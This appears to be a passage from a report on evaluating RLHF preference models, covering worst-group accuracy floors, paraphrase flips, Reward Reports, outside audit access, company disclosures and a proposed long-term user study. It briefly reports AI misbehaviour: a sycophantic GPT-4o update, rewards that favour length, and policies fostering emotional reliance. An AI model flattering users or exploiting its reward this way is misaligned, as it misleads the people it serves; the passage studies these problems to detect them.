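A developer who looks only at average accuracy picks A, but A fails both limits, so a developer who applies them picks B. The limits cover only representation and reliability, two of the eight properties that a sociotechnical standard would test.

Choosing model B over model A lowers overall accuracy. Suppose both models are least accurate for the same group, which supplies 100 of the 1,000 test comparisons. Model A gets 56 of that group's comparisons right and 684 of the other 900. Model B gets 66 and 644. Switching from A to B gains 10 correct predictions for that group and loses 40 for everyone else.

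The developer could argue that A hardly represents that group, since 56 percent is barely better than a coin flip, while B is still about 72 percent accurate for everyone else. Frick and colleagues give another reason to look beyond the average. They found that a preference model's scores in its weakest categories predicted downstream performance better than its average score did, although their categories were kinds of prompt, not groups of people.

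Instead of setting a floor, the developer could combine the average and the worst group's accuracy in one score. If w is the weight on the worst group, model A scores 74 − 18w and model B scores 71 − 5w, so B scores higher whenever w is above 3/13, or about 23 percent. With a floor, no gain in average accuracy can make up for a failure. A floor only works if the developer enforces it even when the average looks good. A third model with 85 percent average accuracy and 59 percent for its worst group would therefore fail, though this may seem harsh for one missing point. In April 2025, OpenAI did something similar to waiving a floor when it let users' approval outweigh expert testers' doubts. It has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

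A floor for the worst group can also fail a model by chance, because the lowest of several noisy results usually understates that group's true accuracy. Suppose a model is truly 62 percent accurate for each of ten groups, and the developer tests 400 independent comparisons per group. The lowest result will average about 58 percent, and at least one group will fall below a 60 percent floor about nine times in ten. The developer should retest failing groups on fresh comparisons before rejecting the model. A fixed floor can also be impossible to meet if a group's members disagree so much that no model could reach 60 percent accuracy for them.

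The number of flips can also be misleading. If model A's flips mostly involve responses with nearly equal scores, they may do little harm in best-of-N sampling. A developer could separately report how often a paraphrase reverses a score gap of at least 1.0.

### Who has to justify the limits

Engineers can largely justify the limit on flips by training policies with preference models that flip more or less often and measuring how much worse the answers become. The right limit depends on the use, and it can probably be higher for a tool that only filters out terrible answers than for one that ranks medical advice.

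Whoever sets the minimum performance for the worst-served group is deciding who bears the model's errors, and engineers have no special authority to make that decision. The developer should explain the minimum both to the people for whom B is better and to those for whom it is worse. For a medical chatbot, patients and clinicians should be able to challenge the minimum before the developer tests any models, because afterwards it is easy to pick one that the developer's preferred model already meets. A hospital that adopts someone else's preference model would have to set and defend limits for its own patients.

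Although B meets both limits, the developer would still have to train a policy with it and check that policy, since habits can spread as the goblins did. If neither model had passed, the developer could collect more comparisons from the worst-served group, restrict the model to uses where its faults matter less, or not use it.

### Recording the decision

A written record lets other people check whether a developer followed its own limits. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that describes what a system optimises for, why its designers chose that goal, and what happens after release. A Reward Report has six sections, covering basic details, the intent behind the optimisation, the people and institutions affected, the implementation, the evaluation and future maintenance. Lambert and colleagues later recommended these reports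 for RLHF.

The format suits preference models because it separates performance metrics, which are part of the reward or help designers tune the system, from oversight metrics, which designers only monitor. Gilbert and colleagues give differences between demographic groups as an example of an oversight metric and ask designers to explain why it isn't part of the reward. One good reason is to keep the metric independent of training. A developer who trains a preference model to ignore a set of paraphrases can no longer use those paraphrases to test its robustness.

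The next table shows some of the questions in a Reward Report, with invented answers for model B.

| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| What is the goal? | Ranking answers for a general assistant, not for medical advice |
| What are the oversight metrics? | Accuracy for each group and flips after a paraphrase |
| Where do the standards come from? | The developer proposed 60 and 10 percent and revised its reasons after consulting users |
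| What would trigger a review? | A missed limit, a new reward signal or a request from a user group with the right to demand an audit |
| What changed? | B replaced A, at a cost of three points of average accuracy |

The last row belongs in the changelog, which Gilbert and colleagues consider the main difference between their format and other documentation. Model cards, a common format for describing a model at release, don't track how the model and its surroundings change together. For example, users may come to prefer a style of answer they are used to, and their clicks may then train the next preference model. Gilbert and colleagues call such a change in the system's surroundings exogenous feedback.

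Gilbert and colleagues worked with the designers of BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot that learned from its users' feedback, to write a report on the system. Their questions included how often Meta would retrain the model, which outputs would make the designers take it offline, and who could veto its public operation. These are also good questions for a preference model. Gilbert and colleagues illustrate the report format with several systems but don't test whether writing a report changes anyone's decisions.

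The GPT-4o case shows why a written goal needs a matching test. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI didn't test for it before launch. A Reward Report could have linked the goal to a test by naming sycophancy as an oversight metric and setting a limit in advance. OpenAI could still have ignored the limit, but it would have had to record why.

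### What outsiders can inspect

A Reward Report is still the developer's own account, and outsiders need access to check it. Lambert and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that anyone who can use a closed chatbot can look for attacks on it, but nobody outside the company can do the same with a private preference model. The company may also use that preference model to train its next chatbot, so an undetected fault can affect that chatbot too.

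Different kinds of access make different tests possible:

| What outsiders can use | What they can test |
|---|---|
| Only the policy | Its answers to different users, but not which reward signal caused them |
| A service that returns the preference model's scores | Paraphrases, dialects, identities, unexpectedly high scores, and accuracy on their own comparisons |
| The preference model itself | All of the above, plus its internal features and its effect on a new policy |
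| The comparisons and raters' backgrounds | Who supplied the preferences and how often they disagreed |

A scoring service would be a useful compromise. An auditor could send 1,000 pairs of texts and calculate most of the results for models A and B from the scores, without receiving the preference model. Companies worried that competitors would train their own models on the scores could limit requests and give access only to approved auditors. When a policy learns from several signals, auditors would also need the combined reward, because each signal can look harmless by itself.

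Lambert and colleagues called for full or partial public releases of preference models and thought companies should tell users which preferences a model is meant to have. They warned that DPO could make the values in a policy harder to inspect because it produces no separate preference model to test.

### What companies disclosed in 2026

Company documents from 2026 describe policies in detail but contain very little about preference models. The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning teaches the model to reason before it answers, but doesn't mention a preference model, raters or comparisons. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary of the card, attributes Astra's better alignment partly to improved grading during reinforcement learning, but doesn't describe the graders.

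The card does include many tests of the policy. One uses simulated users to see whether long conversations lead to emotional reliance, a topic OpenAI had studied in 2025 but not yet made part of its launch process. Such tests are valuable, but they can't show whether the reward favoured reliance and other training suppressed it. If so, the same reward could lead to reliance in a later model.

HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians, can reward length, so OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. In the card, OpenAI reports Astra's score both before this correction (68.2) and after it (64.7). A developer could publish a similar figure for a preference model, such as how many points it adds for 500 characters of padding.

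Anthropic and OpenAI also publish summaries of their training data for models on the EU market. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" for both text and images. Anthropic may also train on chats that users report with thumbs buttons or allow it to use, and on data from employees' use of internal models. The summary doesn't identify who made the comparisons or describe how Anthropic tested any preference model. The separate system card for Claude Opus 5 has a section on crowd workers, but it is less than a page long, according to the table of contents.

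OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reveals even less about preferences. OpenAI may use interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, and it worked with experienced professionals to create examples of real work. The summary doesn't mention comparisons. Both companies fill in the same form, which covers web crawlers, licensed data, user data and synthetic data but has no questions about raters or preference models. The form could include a few questions about who the raters were, what instructions they followed and how accurate the model is for each group. The answers would reveal more without exposing anyone's private conversations.

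### An experiment to test the standard

This testing and documentation is worthwhile only if developers learn something from it that they couldn't learn from downstream performance. To find out, researchers could train policies that perform equally well but come from preference models with different results on these tests, then follow the people who use those policies.

The researchers would first build two sets of preference models from the same base model, with high average accuracy in both. Models in one set would resemble A, with a poorly served group and many flips, and models in the other would resemble B. They would then train a policy with each model and keep pairs of policies, one from each set, that users like about equally. With 2,400 independent votes, they could measure a policy's win rate to within about two percentage points. Some pairs will match only by luck, so the researchers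 should check the selected pairs again with new votes.

Next, the researchers would randomly assign consenting users to one of the policies for several months, without telling them which. A/B tests that last a few days can miss slow effects, as OpenAI's emphasis on long-term satisfaction suggests. But satisfaction is a poor main outcome even over months, because people may be satisfied with a chatbot that makes them dependent. Better outcomes to measure would include whether users acted on false information, whether advice still seemed useful a month later, and whether they spent less time with other people. The researchers should choose these outcomes in advance and report them for each group.

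Suppose 25 percent of users act on false information with one kind of policy and 20 percent with the other. By the same calculation as for accuracy gaps between groups, the researchers need about 1,090 users for each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. To have the same chance of detecting it within a group that makes up a tenth of users, they need that many people from the group for each kind, so they would have to recruit extra members of the group or enrol more than 10,000 users for each kind.

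The number of policies matters as much as the number of users. Suppose that, because of chance in training, results on this outcome have a standard deviation of two points across policies trained in the same way. With one policy of each kind, this variation alone would give the comparison a standard error of 2 × √2 = 2.8 points, however many users took part. With eight of each, it would fall to 1.0. The researchers should also vary group accuracy and flips separately in some of the models, so that they can tell which of the two helped users.

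If users of the B-like policies did better, the tests would have revealed something that the votes did not. If there were no difference, developers would have less reason to run the tests when choosing a preference model to train a single policy. Developers might still run the tests on a model that several teams share, or because they consider it unfair to represent one group badly. The experiment would also need a rule for stopping early, since some participants could be given a policy as harmful as the withdrawn GPT-4o update.

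The published experiments by Frick, Malik, Razin, Wen and their colleagues stop well short of this. Frick and colleagues came closest, because real people voted on their policies, but they didn't follow users over time. Companies that already run A/B tests could have done a longer study privately, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

Some of Malik and colleagues' preference models had very different benchmark scores but produced almost equally good policies. Researchers could start with fewer resources by training a similar set, running the group and paraphrase tests on the preference models, and seeing whether the results predict any differences that users notice between the policies.
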